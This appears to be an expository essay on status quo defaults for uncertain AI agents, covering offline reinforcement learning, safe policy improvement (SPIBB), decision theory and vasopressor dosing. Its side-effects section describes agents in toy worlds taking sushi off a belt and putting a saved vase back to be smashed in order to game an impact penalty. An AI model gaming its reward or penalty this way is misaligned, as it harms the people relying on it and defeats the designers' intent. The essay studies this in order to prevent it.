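# Should AI agents favour the status quo action when they are uncertain?

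## Three meanings of the status quo action

A status quo action is the action an agent favours by default when it does not know which of its options is best. The agent can be a person, an institution or a piece of software. The designers of an AI system have to choose in advance what it does when it has little evidence. A common answer is that it should leave things as they are, but that instruction is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters most when the system has to rely on the default.

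### One pump, three defaults

Suppose an AI agent controls a pump that delivers norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, into an intensive care patient's vein at a steady rate. The patient has septic shock, meaning that an infection has made their blood pressure dangerously low. Their mean arterial pressure (roughly, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) has stayed near 70 mm Hg for hours, but now it drifts below 60. The agent cannot tell why, and its designers have told it to keep to the status quo when it is unsure.

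The agent could leave the pump alone. The rate stays where it was, the pressure keeps falling, and the agent has done nothing.

The status quo action could also mean keeping the infusion going. At first this looks the same as leaving the pump alone, but the syringe is small. According to *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps*, staff generally have to change over the pumps several times a day, and up to a third of changeovers in earlier studies made the patient's circulation unstable. The body clears norepinephrine within minutes, so once the syringe is empty, doing nothing ends the treatment, and continuing it requires a delicate syringe change. *Modified Quick Change Method for Norepinephrine Syringe Exchange in Critically Ill Patients* (Iwamoto, Kanou and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of swapping the syringe in 21 patients.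 In the ten minutes after the swap, mean blood pressure dipped on average about 9 mm Hg below its earlier level with one method and about 11 mm Hg with the other.

The agent could also raise the dose, as clinicians usually do when blood pressure falls. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international *Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend an initial target of 65 mm Hg. They advise clinicians to adjust vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to keep the patient within about 5 mm Hg of that target, and suggest adding another drug, vasopressin, if the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing. An agent that follows this practice changes the dose to keep to the same rule.

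| What "keep the status quo" means | What stays the same | When pressure falls | When the syringe runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The agent's hands stay off the pump | Leave the rate alone | Let the drug stop |
| Continue the present course | The drug and its rate | Leave the rate alone | Swap the syringe |
| Follow the usual practice | The rule that sets the dose | Raise the dose | Swap the syringe |

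While the patient is stable and the syringe is full, all three instructions produce the same behaviour, so a designer who tests the agent only under those conditions will not find out which one the agent has learned.

"The usual practice" can mean what clinicians do or what their guidelines advise, and an agent that copies one may run the same pump differently from an agent that copies the other. *Vasopressor Use for Severe Hypotension* recorded hourly pressures and doses for 56 patients in six Canadian centres. Pressure on vasopressors averaged 75 mm Hg, well above the 65 in the guidelines, and it varied by centre. It did not vary with whether the patient had a history of high blood pressure, although the guidelines of the time advised a higher target for such patients. *Current use of vasopressors in septic shock* notes the same gap in large trials and suggests that staff may keep a safety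 margin above the target, or may not turn the dose down when the patient improves. The second would be an example of clinical inertia, the failure to adjust treatment when the evidence calls for it. Higher pressure can also do harm. *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* describes a large randomised trial in which a target of 80 to 85 mm Hg saved no more lives than a target of 65 to 70, while atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, occurred in 7% of patients instead of 3%.

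Software already does a version of this job. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six randomised trials (215 patients in total) of controllers that read the blood pressure and set the pump themselves. The controllers kept patients inside the target range for about 34 percentage points more of the time than adjustment by hand did. The trials were small and mostly short, and they did not show a difference in major adverse events. These controllers hold a target that people chose beforehand, and an agent that works out its own dosing rule from records of past treatment is a harder case.

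### The same case in the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time to collect reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For the pump, one policy is "Below 65, raise the rate one step; above 75, lower it one step." The incumbent policy is the rule in use before the agent arrived. Here, that is the clinicians' actual habits, which they may never have written down. Reinforcement learning papers usually call it the behaviour policy or the baseline.

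To compare policies, one needs a measure of how well they do. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of the value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Value is the total reward expected from following the policy. The Q-value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. Choosing between raising the dose and holding it means comparing the Q-values of those two actions.

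*Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) divides doses of vasopressors and of intravenous fluids into five levels each, so the agent has 25 possible actions. The agent receives a reward only at the end, +1 if the patient survived and −1 if not. If we ignore discounting, a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of survival, since 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Because the reward depends only on survival, two policies that save the same number of patients get the same score, even if one causes twice the side effects.

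An agent cannot learn dosing by experimenting on critically ill patients, so researchers turn to offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed record of past decisions and outcomes. The main obstacle, as Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is that the record contains only the actions the incumbent policy chose. They define the support of a state as the set of actions that appear in the data for that state more often than some small threshold. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 records of patients whose blood pressure fell below 60 on norepinephrine. Clinicians raised the dose in 940 of them, held it in 55 and lowered it in 5. With a threshold of 1%, raising and holding the dose are in the support and lowering it is not, though the data on holding are sparse.

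The agent lacks knowledge about lowering the dose that more data could supply. This is called epistemic uncertainty. It differs from the chance that remains even when the odds are known exactly; for example, some patients die even under the best treatment. Chenreddy and Delage (2026) point out in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that epistemic uncertainty is a particular problem where the incumbent policy systematically avoids certain actions. Clinicians rarely lower the dose in a crashing patient, presumably for good reason, so the records contain almost nothing on how such patients fare when it is lowered.

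These terms show which default an appeal to uncertainty can support. If the reason to keep to the status quo is that its results are better known, then in the invented hospital the argument favours raising the dose, because the results of leaving the pump alone are less well known there, however cautious that looks. Research on learned treatment policies accordingly compares those policies with clinicians. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) could not test its policy on live patients, so it reports how often the policy picks the clinician's action, how probable it makes that action, and how much its spread of choices differs from the clinicians'. All three measure how closely the policy matches the clinicians, not whether the clinicians were right.

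### Bias and default

Psychologists and economists use "status quo bias" to mean the error of preferring an option because it is the existing arrangement. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire about decisions such as how to invest an inheritance or which job to take. Some students saw the options presented equally, while others saw one of them described as the existing arrangement. No student saw more than one version of a question, so the experimenters could compare how popular an option was when it was described as the existing arrangement and when it was not.

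In one question, students chose how a highway safety commission should split its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When no option was labelled as the status quo, 18% chose to give 70% to cars and 30% to roads. When that split was the commission's current budget, 52% chose it, compared with 16% when a different split was current. Pooling all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if a quarter of people would choose an option from four when none was labelled as the status quo, 38.5% would choose it when it was the status quo.

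The students were unpaid, and only a few dozen of them answered each version of a question, but the main effect has held up fairly well. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 people each. They found good support for the bias in three, including the highway budget. The exception was the choice of colour for a new car. They suggest this is because changing a colour costs nothing and holds no surprises, whereas people may assume that changing jobs has hidden costs and risks even when the question mentions none.

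Switching costs and unknown outcomes are good reasons for an agent to keep the status quo. But the students' preference looks like an error because the label changed their choices even though the questions gave no more information about the labelled option than about the others.

The experiments also combine two of the pump's defaults, since keeping the current arrangement usually meant doing nothing. *Status-quo and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separates them using hypothetical cases in which the current state would change unless the person objected. Preserving it therefore required an action, much as continuing the infusion requires a new syringe. The study compared pairs of cases that differed in one respect and looked at the people whose choice changed between them. When the cases differed in which option required action, 72% of the changed choices favoured the option that required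 none. When they differed in which option was the current state, 51% favoured the current state, no different from chance. At least in these cases, with 50 subjects, people favoured inaction rather than the current state. Someone with that bias might let the syringe run dry and feel that they had left things as they were.

A designer can deliberately make the status quo action the default, give a reason for it (for example, that its results are better known or that mistakes are hard to reverse), and name the evidence that would override it. The default may still be a bad one, but people can debate and test it. An agent can also pick up a leaning towards the status quo that nobody chose. Researchers have begun to test language models for this, and *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes status quo bias among the errors of judgement it measures. A deliberate default and an unchosen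 leaning can be hard to tell apart. An agent that keeps a dose unchanged because the evidence for change is weak behaves, on that occasion, like one that keeps it unchanged out of habit. The difference appears when the evidence improves, or when someone changes which option is labelled the status quo.

### What the choice of baseline does to an agent

Researchers in AI safety ran into the ambiguity from another direction, while trying to stop agents from causing needless damage. An agent with orders to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way if nobody thought to mention vases. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for every departure from some baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the adjusted reward as

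$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'$ is the baseline, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. Everything then depends on what one puts in for $s'$.

The obvious candidate for the status quo is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tried this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, and it could get there just as quickly without touching the food. Under two of the three deviation measures, it took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change from the starting state.

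The next candidate is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at all. This stops the interference, because the customer eats the sushi in that imagined world too, but it creates a new problem. In a second simulation, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off the belt that is carrying it towards destruction. With several versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward, and then put it back on the belt to be smashed. The vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so a saved vase counted as a lasting departure from that world.

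Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli had meanwhile used a different baseline in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They compared the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. Each step then incurs its penalty once, and the agent gains nothing by undoing its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this stepwise baseline in a revised version of their paper, and it avoided both failures. The tests used toy worlds a few squares across, with a perfect model of what inaction would lead to. They are useful because they isolate the cause, since the task was the same each time and changing the baseline was enough to change what the agent did.

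Krakovna and colleagues also describe a case in which their preferred baseline fails. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee all over the seats doesn't count as a side effect. The same problem arises with the infusion pump once the syringe is nearly empty. Measured against inaction, letting the drug stop has no impact, while swapping the syringe to keep the patient alive counts as an intervention. They suggest replacing "do nothing" with something like "follow the road", but concede that this is hard to define for tasks in general. The new baseline would be a competent policy, which for the pump could be a clinician's usual practice.

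### Where the positions part

Once the meaning of the default is settled, there are three main positions on whether an uncertain agent should favour it. The first is that the agent should keep the incumbent policy until data show that something else does better. Ni and colleagues describe most offline reinforcement learning as having leaned this way, by treating uncertainty about actions with sparse data pessimistically. The second is that the agent should judge the incumbent on the same terms as any other option. Ni and colleagues support this by arguing that, for an agent that will go on learning after deployment, a missing record reflects ignorance and is no evidence that the action is bad. The third is that the agent should check, ask or wait before committing. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests something similar for patients who may have sepsis but are not in shock, allowing up to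 three hours of rapid investigation before antibiotics; when shock is present or probable, it calls for the drugs at once. The disagreement is over how heavily sparse data should count against an action, whether staying close to trusted behaviour really limits harm, whether records produced by the incumbent can ever show that it is wrong, how anyone would discover its errors if the agent never departs from it, and whether a check can arrive in time to be worthwhile.

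## The case for keeping the incumbent policy until data show an improvement

One reason to keep the incumbent policy is that a bad replacement can do harm for a long time before anyone replaces it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the examples of software that runs on many devices at once and is slow to patch, and of clinical and farming decisions whose results take years to appear. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) notes that managers of hospitals and investment funds usually won't deploy an untested policy without some guarantee about its performance relative to the current one.

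When an agent picks the action with the highest of several uncertain estimates, that estimate will be too high on average. The agent therefore can't justify acting on it by arguing that best estimates are sometimes wrong but right on average.

### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

Suppose three useless treatments each have a true value of 0, and an analyst estimates each value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the analyst recommends the treatment with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85. With ten useless treatments, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. The chosen option therefore disappoints on average, even though no single estimate is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

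The problem is worse when some options have much less data than others, because the least-studied option has the noisiest estimate and is therefore the most likely to look exceptionally good by chance. Suppose treatment A, the incumbent, has 500 successes in 1,000 cases, and treatment B has 4 in 4. The raw success rates are 50% and 100%, so an agent that relies on them alone switches every patient to B.

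A more careful agent could compare how bad each treatment might plausibly be. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from the true rate. For $n$ cases with an observed success rate $\hat p$, it gives a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence:

$$\hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

The lower bound is 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46 for A and 1.00 − 0.61 = 0.39 for B, so the agent keeps A. If B later reaches 30 successes in 40 cases, its success rate will have fallen to 75%, but its lower bound will have risen to 0.75 − 0.19 = 0.56, so the agent switches to B.

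This calculation doesn't take into account which treatment is the incumbent. A wins because the hospital has been using it and so has a thousand records of it. Hoeffding's bound also overstates A's margin, because it is loose for small samples. An exact binomial calculation puts both treatments at about 0.47, so when one treatment's record is as short as 4 successes in 4 cases, the choice of bound can decide which treatment wins.

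A gentler correction is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards what is typical of its kind, and pulls hardest where the data are fewest. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a similar paper from the following year. It removes much of the exaggeration, but B may still look better than A. If earlier experience suggests that treatments like B work half the time, and the analyst gives that experience the weight of 20 patients, B's estimate falls from 100% to 58%, which still beats A. Someone who wants to keep A at this point has to care more about how bad B might be than about how good it probably is.

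Planning over several steps compounds the error. Reinforcement learning usually estimates the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, which is known as a Bellman backup. If that next action only seems best because its value is overestimated, the overestimate carries back to the decision before it. According to *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026), this is a basic difficulty of offline learning, since the learned policy may choose actions that rarely appear in the data, and errors in their estimated values then spread through training. If a patient needs five decisions in a row, each among three useless treatments with errors like those above, the agent will on average estimate the value of the whole course of treatment at about 4.2, when its true value is zero.

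### Copying the incumbent where the data are thin

Safe policy improvement is the attempt to learn a new policy that, with high probability, does at least about as well as the incumbent. The best-known method is Laroche and colleagues' Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping, or SPIBB. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, that is, the incumbent policy. The method works as follows:

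1. Count how often each action appears in the data for each state.
2. Mark every state-action pair whose count is below a threshold, $N_\wedge$, as uncertain.
3. Build a model of the environment from the data, using the average reward for each action and the observed frequencies of what happened next.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action exactly the probability that the incumbent gives it.
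5. Give all the remaining probability to the well-counted action with the highest Q-value in the model.
6. Recalculate the Q-values for the new policy and repeat step 5 until the policy stops changing.

We can test this argument on the invented hospital from the previous section, which has 1,000 records. Suppose each patient needed only one dosing decision, and that survival scores +1 and death −1.

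| Action | Records | Survivors | Estimated value | Clinicians | SPIBB, threshold 50 | SPIBB, threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the dose | 940 | 658 | 0.40 | 94% | 0% | 94% |
| Hold it | 55 | 41 | 0.49 | 5.5% | 99.5% | 5.5% |
| Lower it | 5 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

An agent that acted on the raw estimates would lower the dose of every crashing patient because of five records. SPIBB keeps the probability of lowering the dose at the clinicians' 0.5% under either threshold. With a threshold of 100, holding the dose is uncertain too, so the new policy is the same as the clinicians'. With a threshold of 50, holding the dose passes, and the agent reverses the hospital's practice because of a difference in survival of about 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a group of 55. Once two actions pass the threshold, SPIBB treats their estimates as exact, so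 nearly all of its caution depends on where the designer sets the threshold.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a relaxed version, in which the agent may choose an uncertain action less often than the incumbent does, but never more often. If only one of the five patients on a lowered dose had survived, this version would never lower the dose, while the strict version would still lower it 0.5% of the time.

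For the strict version they prove a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value of the new policy $\pi$ is no more than $\zeta$ below that of the incumbent $\pi_b$, where

$$\zeta = c - \left(\hat V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi_b}\right), \qquad c = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\left(2^{|S|+1}|S||A|/\delta\right)}{N_\wedge}}$$

The term $c$ is an allowance for error. It grows with $V_{\max}$, the largest total reward possible, and with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. It also grows with the number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, because each adds estimates that could be wrong. It shrinks as the threshold rises, but only with the square root, so halving it requires four times as many records. The difference in brackets is the improvement the model predicts. If this exceeds $c$, $\zeta$ is negative and the guarantee is of a real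 gain. The proof assumes that the state includes everything relevant to what happens next, but hospital records may well omit some of it.

SPIBB can need a very large amount of data before it changes the incumbent policy. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much for a toy problem in which a boat on a river earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. The river has 25 positions and the boat has five possible moves. To guarantee with 95% probability that the new policy scores no more than 8 points below an incumbent that scores about 30, SPIBB would need roughly 1.8 million records of each move in each position. With fewer, it would return the incumbent unchanged, so the paper leaves it out of that experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* and *Data-Efficient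 Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduce the data needed by giving the algorithm some information about how the environment works, for example that the level in a syringe has no effect on an infection.

SPIBB also needs the incumbent policy's action probabilities, which clinicians have rarely written down. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates them from the data.

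### How SPIBB did in experiments

Laroche and colleagues' 2019 experiments mostly used thresholds such as 10 or 20, far below what a useful guarantee requires, so the results are evidence of how the method behaves but do not test the theorem. For the smaller problems, they generated a random dataset, trained a policy on it with each method, and calculated each policy's true performance, repeating this 100,000 times. They reported the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1%. The worst-1% average is the better measure of the risk of a disastrous update.

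Laroche and colleagues tested an agent that had to cross a grid of 25 squares from corner to corner, with each move going in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The incumbent policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary offline learning, which builds a model from the data and treats it as accurate, beat the incumbent on average, but it fairly often learned a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from a very large dataset. Laroche and colleagues explain that the incumbent took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contained only one or two examples of them. If one of those happened to turn out well, the learned policy tried to take a shortcut that did not exist. A second experiment supports this explanation. When the data came from a policy that moved at random, and so tried every action reasonably often, ordinary learning became safe with 100 recorded journeys.

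The relaxed version of SPIBB outperformed the incumbent policy even in the worst 1% of runs. The strict version did slightly worse, and underperformed the incumbent only with low thresholds and the smallest datasets.

Avoiding the unknown is not enough to make a policy useful. One cautious method, which had no incumbent to fall back on, chose the policy with the best result under the worst plausible model. The agents it trained stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were most plentiful, and ignored the goal, which the incumbent reached despite its faults. Another method subtracted a penalty for rarely tried actions. With a penalty weight of 0.003, it did very well on average, though some runs on small datasets were still catastrophic. At 0.004 or above, its agents also ignored the goal, and at 0.002 or below, it behaved like ordinary learning.

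Laroche and colleagues then generated random environments with 50 states and varied how good the incumbent policy was. When the incumbent was very good, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning and the penalty method were safer and performed better on average when the incumbent was bad, and SPIBB was too conservative until it had more data.

"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" also tests SPIBB with a neural network on a simulated helicopter. Because the helicopter's states are continuous, the algorithm estimates counts from the number of similar situations in the data, and it falls back on the incumbent when a count is below a set threshold. Without SPIBB, the same network learned policies that were significantly worse than the incumbent on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. With SPIBB, the average was better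 than the incumbent's at every threshold from 1 upwards, and the worst 10% of runs were better at thresholds of 8 or more. All of the paper's experiments are simulations in which the researchers knew the incumbent's probabilities exactly, but they show overestimation causing real damage and the fallback preventing most of it.

### The softer version and its broken proof

A strict threshold is crude. An action with 49 records is untouchable, while the agent can choose one with 51 all the time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the threshold with a budget. In each state, the new policy $\pi$ must satisfy

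$$\sum_{a} e(s,a)\,\left|\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)\right| \le \epsilon$$

where $e(s,a)$ is an error estimate that shrinks as the count grows. Shifting probability to or from a well-recorded action uses up little of the budget $\epsilon$, and doing the same with a rare action uses up a lot. This version, Soft-SPIBB, found better policies than SPIBB in tests, and it came with a proof of safety.

Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof fails. It assumes that uncertainty does not grow much from one step to the next, specifically that the expected error at the next step is less than $1/\gamma$ times the current error, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In their counterexample, a state has a single action that leads to one of two end states with equal chance. If the data contain 100 visits to the starting state, they contain about 50 to each end state. Since the error shrinks with the square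 root of the count, it is about 1.41 times larger at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. With more branches, the error grows by an even larger factor. Scholl and colleagues also searched the kind of random environments used in the Soft-SPIBB paper and found no cases where the assumption held for discount factors above 0.6.

Their fix adds a second condition, that in every state the new policy's choices must be at least as good on average as the incumbent's, judged by the total rewards that followed each action in the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy that meets both conditions loses at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the incumbent, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of the total reward.

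In the river problem, the budget was set so that the repaired method guaranteed at least 21.5 points, compared with the incumbent's 29.5 and a best possible score of 43.1. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs by a wide margin. With 5,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6, about the same as the incumbent. With a million steps, they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper error estimate. The repaired guarantee is therefore usable where SPIBB's was not, though the method still needs a great deal of data to improve much on the incumbent.

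Despite its broken proof, Soft-SPIBB did slightly better than the repaired version in Scholl and colleagues' comparison. The best performer in the family was a variant with no proof, which counts a change against the budget only when the agent chooses an uncertain action more often than the incumbent does. In the same comparison, methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions did better on average, especially with plenty of data, while methods that restrict how far the policy can depart from the incumbent did better in the worst 1% of runs.

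Most of these guarantees apply to problems small enough to list every state in a table. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove a related result for agents that use neural networks and keep learning as they act, provided each update stays close to the current policy. Many practical training methods use a penalty to encourage the same closeness, but they lack such a proof.

### Better under every plausible model

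SPIBB uses counts as a rough substitute for a more general rule, which is to leave the incumbent only for something that is better under every model the data leave plausible. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule of this kind for human decisions in 1986, in a discussion paper that later appeared as a journal article. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, starts from the observation that people often don't have a single probability in mind for an uncertain event. He gives the decision maker a whole set of probability distributions, $\Pi$, and says that they prefer option $x$ to option $y$ only if

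$$E_{p}[x] > E_{p}[y] \quad \text{for every } p \in \Pi$$

If some of the distributions favour $x$ and others favour $y$, the decision maker prefers neither. This leaves many choices open, so Bewley adds an inertia assumption that the decision maker stays with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative. By the status quo he means what the decision maker was already planning to do. For the infusion pump, that is closer to following the usual practice than to leaving the pump alone.

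In the example of the two treatments, A's plausible success rates run from 0.46 to 0.54, and B's run from 0.39 to 1 after four successes in four cases. These ranges overlap, so the decision maker keeps A. After 30 successes in 40 cases, B's lowest plausible rate is 0.56, which is above A's highest, so the decision maker switches to B.

Bewley's rule is stricter than comparing lower bounds. Six successes in six would lift B's lower bound to 0.50, above A's 0.46. But B might still work 50% of the time and A 54%, so Bewley's decision maker would wait for eight successes in eight. The rules differ more if B is the incumbent. An agent that compares lower bounds gives the incumbent no special weight, so after four successes in four it drops B for A, which has more data behind it. Bewley's decision maker keeps B because it is the incumbent and the data don't yet show that A is better.

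Bewley calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", so someone who picked the other option would be no less rational. Inertia offers stability. A person who chooses haphazardly between options they can't rank might pay a little to swap A for B, then swap B for C and C for A, and finish where they started with less money. Inertia prevents this because every swap has to be an improvement under all the distributions. It also makes life simpler, since plans change less often.

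Petrik and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. They look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the incumbent:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M}\;\left(V_M^{\pi}-V_M^{\pi_b}\right)$$

Here $M$ ranges over all the models that fit the data. The difference in brackets, with its sign reversed, is the regret relative to the baseline, which is how much worse off one would be after leaving the incumbent. The answer can never be below zero, because keeping the incumbent is always allowed and gives a difference of zero.

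It is important to compare both policies under the same model. A common alternative accepts a new policy only if its worst plausible result beats the incumbent's best plausible result, which can be far too strict. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the new policy gains 1 point at a step that the data describe well. Both policies then take the same action at an uncertain step, which is worth either +10 or −10. The new policy's worst result is −9 and the incumbent's best is +10, so the strict test rejects the new policy, even though it is 1 point better under either model. The incumbent can even fail the strict test when compared with itself. Much of an agent's uncertainty affects every option equally, and that kind of uncertainty is no reason to keep the incumbent.

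Sometimes the safest way to improve on the incumbent policy is to choose at random between new actions. In another of their examples, one new action gains 1 point under one model and nothing under the other, and a second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an average gain of half a point whichever model is true.

Finding the best policy by this measure is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Petrik and colleagues therefore tested an approximation that treats the effects of the incumbent's own actions as known. In simulations of customers on a website and of buying and selling electricity with a battery, it usually improved on the incumbent by more than the other methods did, particularly with little data. Trusting the estimated model could produce a policy significantly worse than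 the incumbent. Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation has no formal proof and gives no protection when the incumbent tries every action at least occasionally, since it then treats the effects of every action as known. They developed SPIBB to address these problems.

### What the guarantee leaves open

All these guarantees are relative to the incumbent. If 40% of patients die under current practice, a new policy under which 40% die satisfies them, and so does keeping current practice. The guarantees also cover only what the reward measures, and only on average, so some patients can do worse under a policy that satisfies them.

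The argument therefore needs some reason to think the incumbent is decent. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, suggest that somebody's choice of this option as the default may carry information. An employee who knows little about pensions might do well to accept the standard contribution, on the assumption that whoever designed the form picked what suits most people. They add that such imitation can also lead a whole crowd to copy a poor choice.

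The SPIBB experiments offer a little evidence that an incumbent policy's choices reflect what works. In the grid experiment, the relaxed version of the algorithm, which can drop rare actions but can't choose them more often, beat the strict version when the incumbent had collected the data, but not when a random policy had. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the incumbent's tendency to choose better-than-average actions, which made the actions it rarely took more likely to be poor. But they had built that incumbent to be reasonably good, scoring 0.4 out of a possible 0.6, and a designer can't count on the same in a hospital or a company.

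Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that safe policy improvement assumes a safe baseline, and they add a separate protection. People specify which states are unsafe, and a "shield" then limits the agent to actions that, according to the data, have a high probability of keeping it out of those states. In their experiments, adding the shield improved both average and worst-case performance, most of all when data were scarce. The shield gives the agent a standard of safety that doesn't depend on what the incumbent policy did, but somebody has to know which states to avoid.

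## How training methods hold an agent close to past behaviour

SPIBB relies on counts, which are hard to keep when no two situations are quite alike. For larger problems, researchers use neural networks and need other ways to stop the agent from relying on estimates based on little data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) sorts these methods into two "possibly overlapping" families. Policy constraints use a limit or penalty to keep the learned policy close to the incumbent, while pessimism lowers the estimated value of actions that the data cover badly. Both discourage rare actions, but they can have opposite effects on common ones.

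### Done often or known well

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of similar patients, each of whom received one of three drugs. The last column gives the 95% lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality, as in the previous section.

| | Records | Survived | Share of past choices | Lower bound on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual drug | 900 | 270 (30%) | 90% | 26% |
| Newer drug | 90 | 54 (60%) | 9% | 47% |
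| Rare drug | 10 | 8 (80%) | 1% | 41% |

The hospital has good evidence that its usual drug is bad. A pessimistic agent picks the drug with the highest lower bound on its estimated benefit, so it gives everyone the newer drug. A policy constraint pulls the agent back towards the usual drug because that is what clinicians gave. Ignorance about the alternatives is a weak reason to keep to the status quo here, since even a cautious estimate for the newer drug is far above the usual drug's record.

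If the hospital had a hundred times as many records with the same survival rates, the rare drug's lower bound would rise to 76%, and the pessimistic agent would switch to it. But the drug would still make up 1% of past choices, so a constraint based on how often each drug was chosen would discourage the switch as strongly as before.

### Choosing only among recorded actions

A neural network will estimate a value for any action, including one that nobody has ever tried. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed how much harm this can do when an agent learns only from records. One agent learned to control a simulated hopping robot by trial and error. A second agent used the same algorithm and learned from the same records at the same time, but never controlled the robot. It did much worse in every trial. When the first agent overestimated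 an action, it could try the action and correct its estimate from the result, but the second agent could not.

Their remedy is batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ. In a small problem, the agent updates its value estimates with

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left(r + \gamma \max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $s'$ is the next state and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of records. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over every possible action in the next state. BCQ takes it only over actions that someone took there.

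If the environment is deterministic and the records follow each episode to its end, this rule does at least as well as the incumbent from any recorded state. Determinism matters a lot here because it makes one record enough to show what an action does, whereas one patient's record shows very little about what a drug does. Of the three drugs, the rule would choose the rare one, because its ten records are enough to put it in the data and its 80% survival rate is the highest observed.

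When actions are continuous, such as the rate of a pump, exact repeats hardly ever occur. The neural-network version of BCQ therefore works as follows:

1. A generative model, trained on the records, proposes $n$ actions that resemble what the incumbent did in similar situations.
2. Another network adjusts each proposal by at most $\Phi$ to raise its estimated value.
3. The agent takes the proposal with the highest estimated value.

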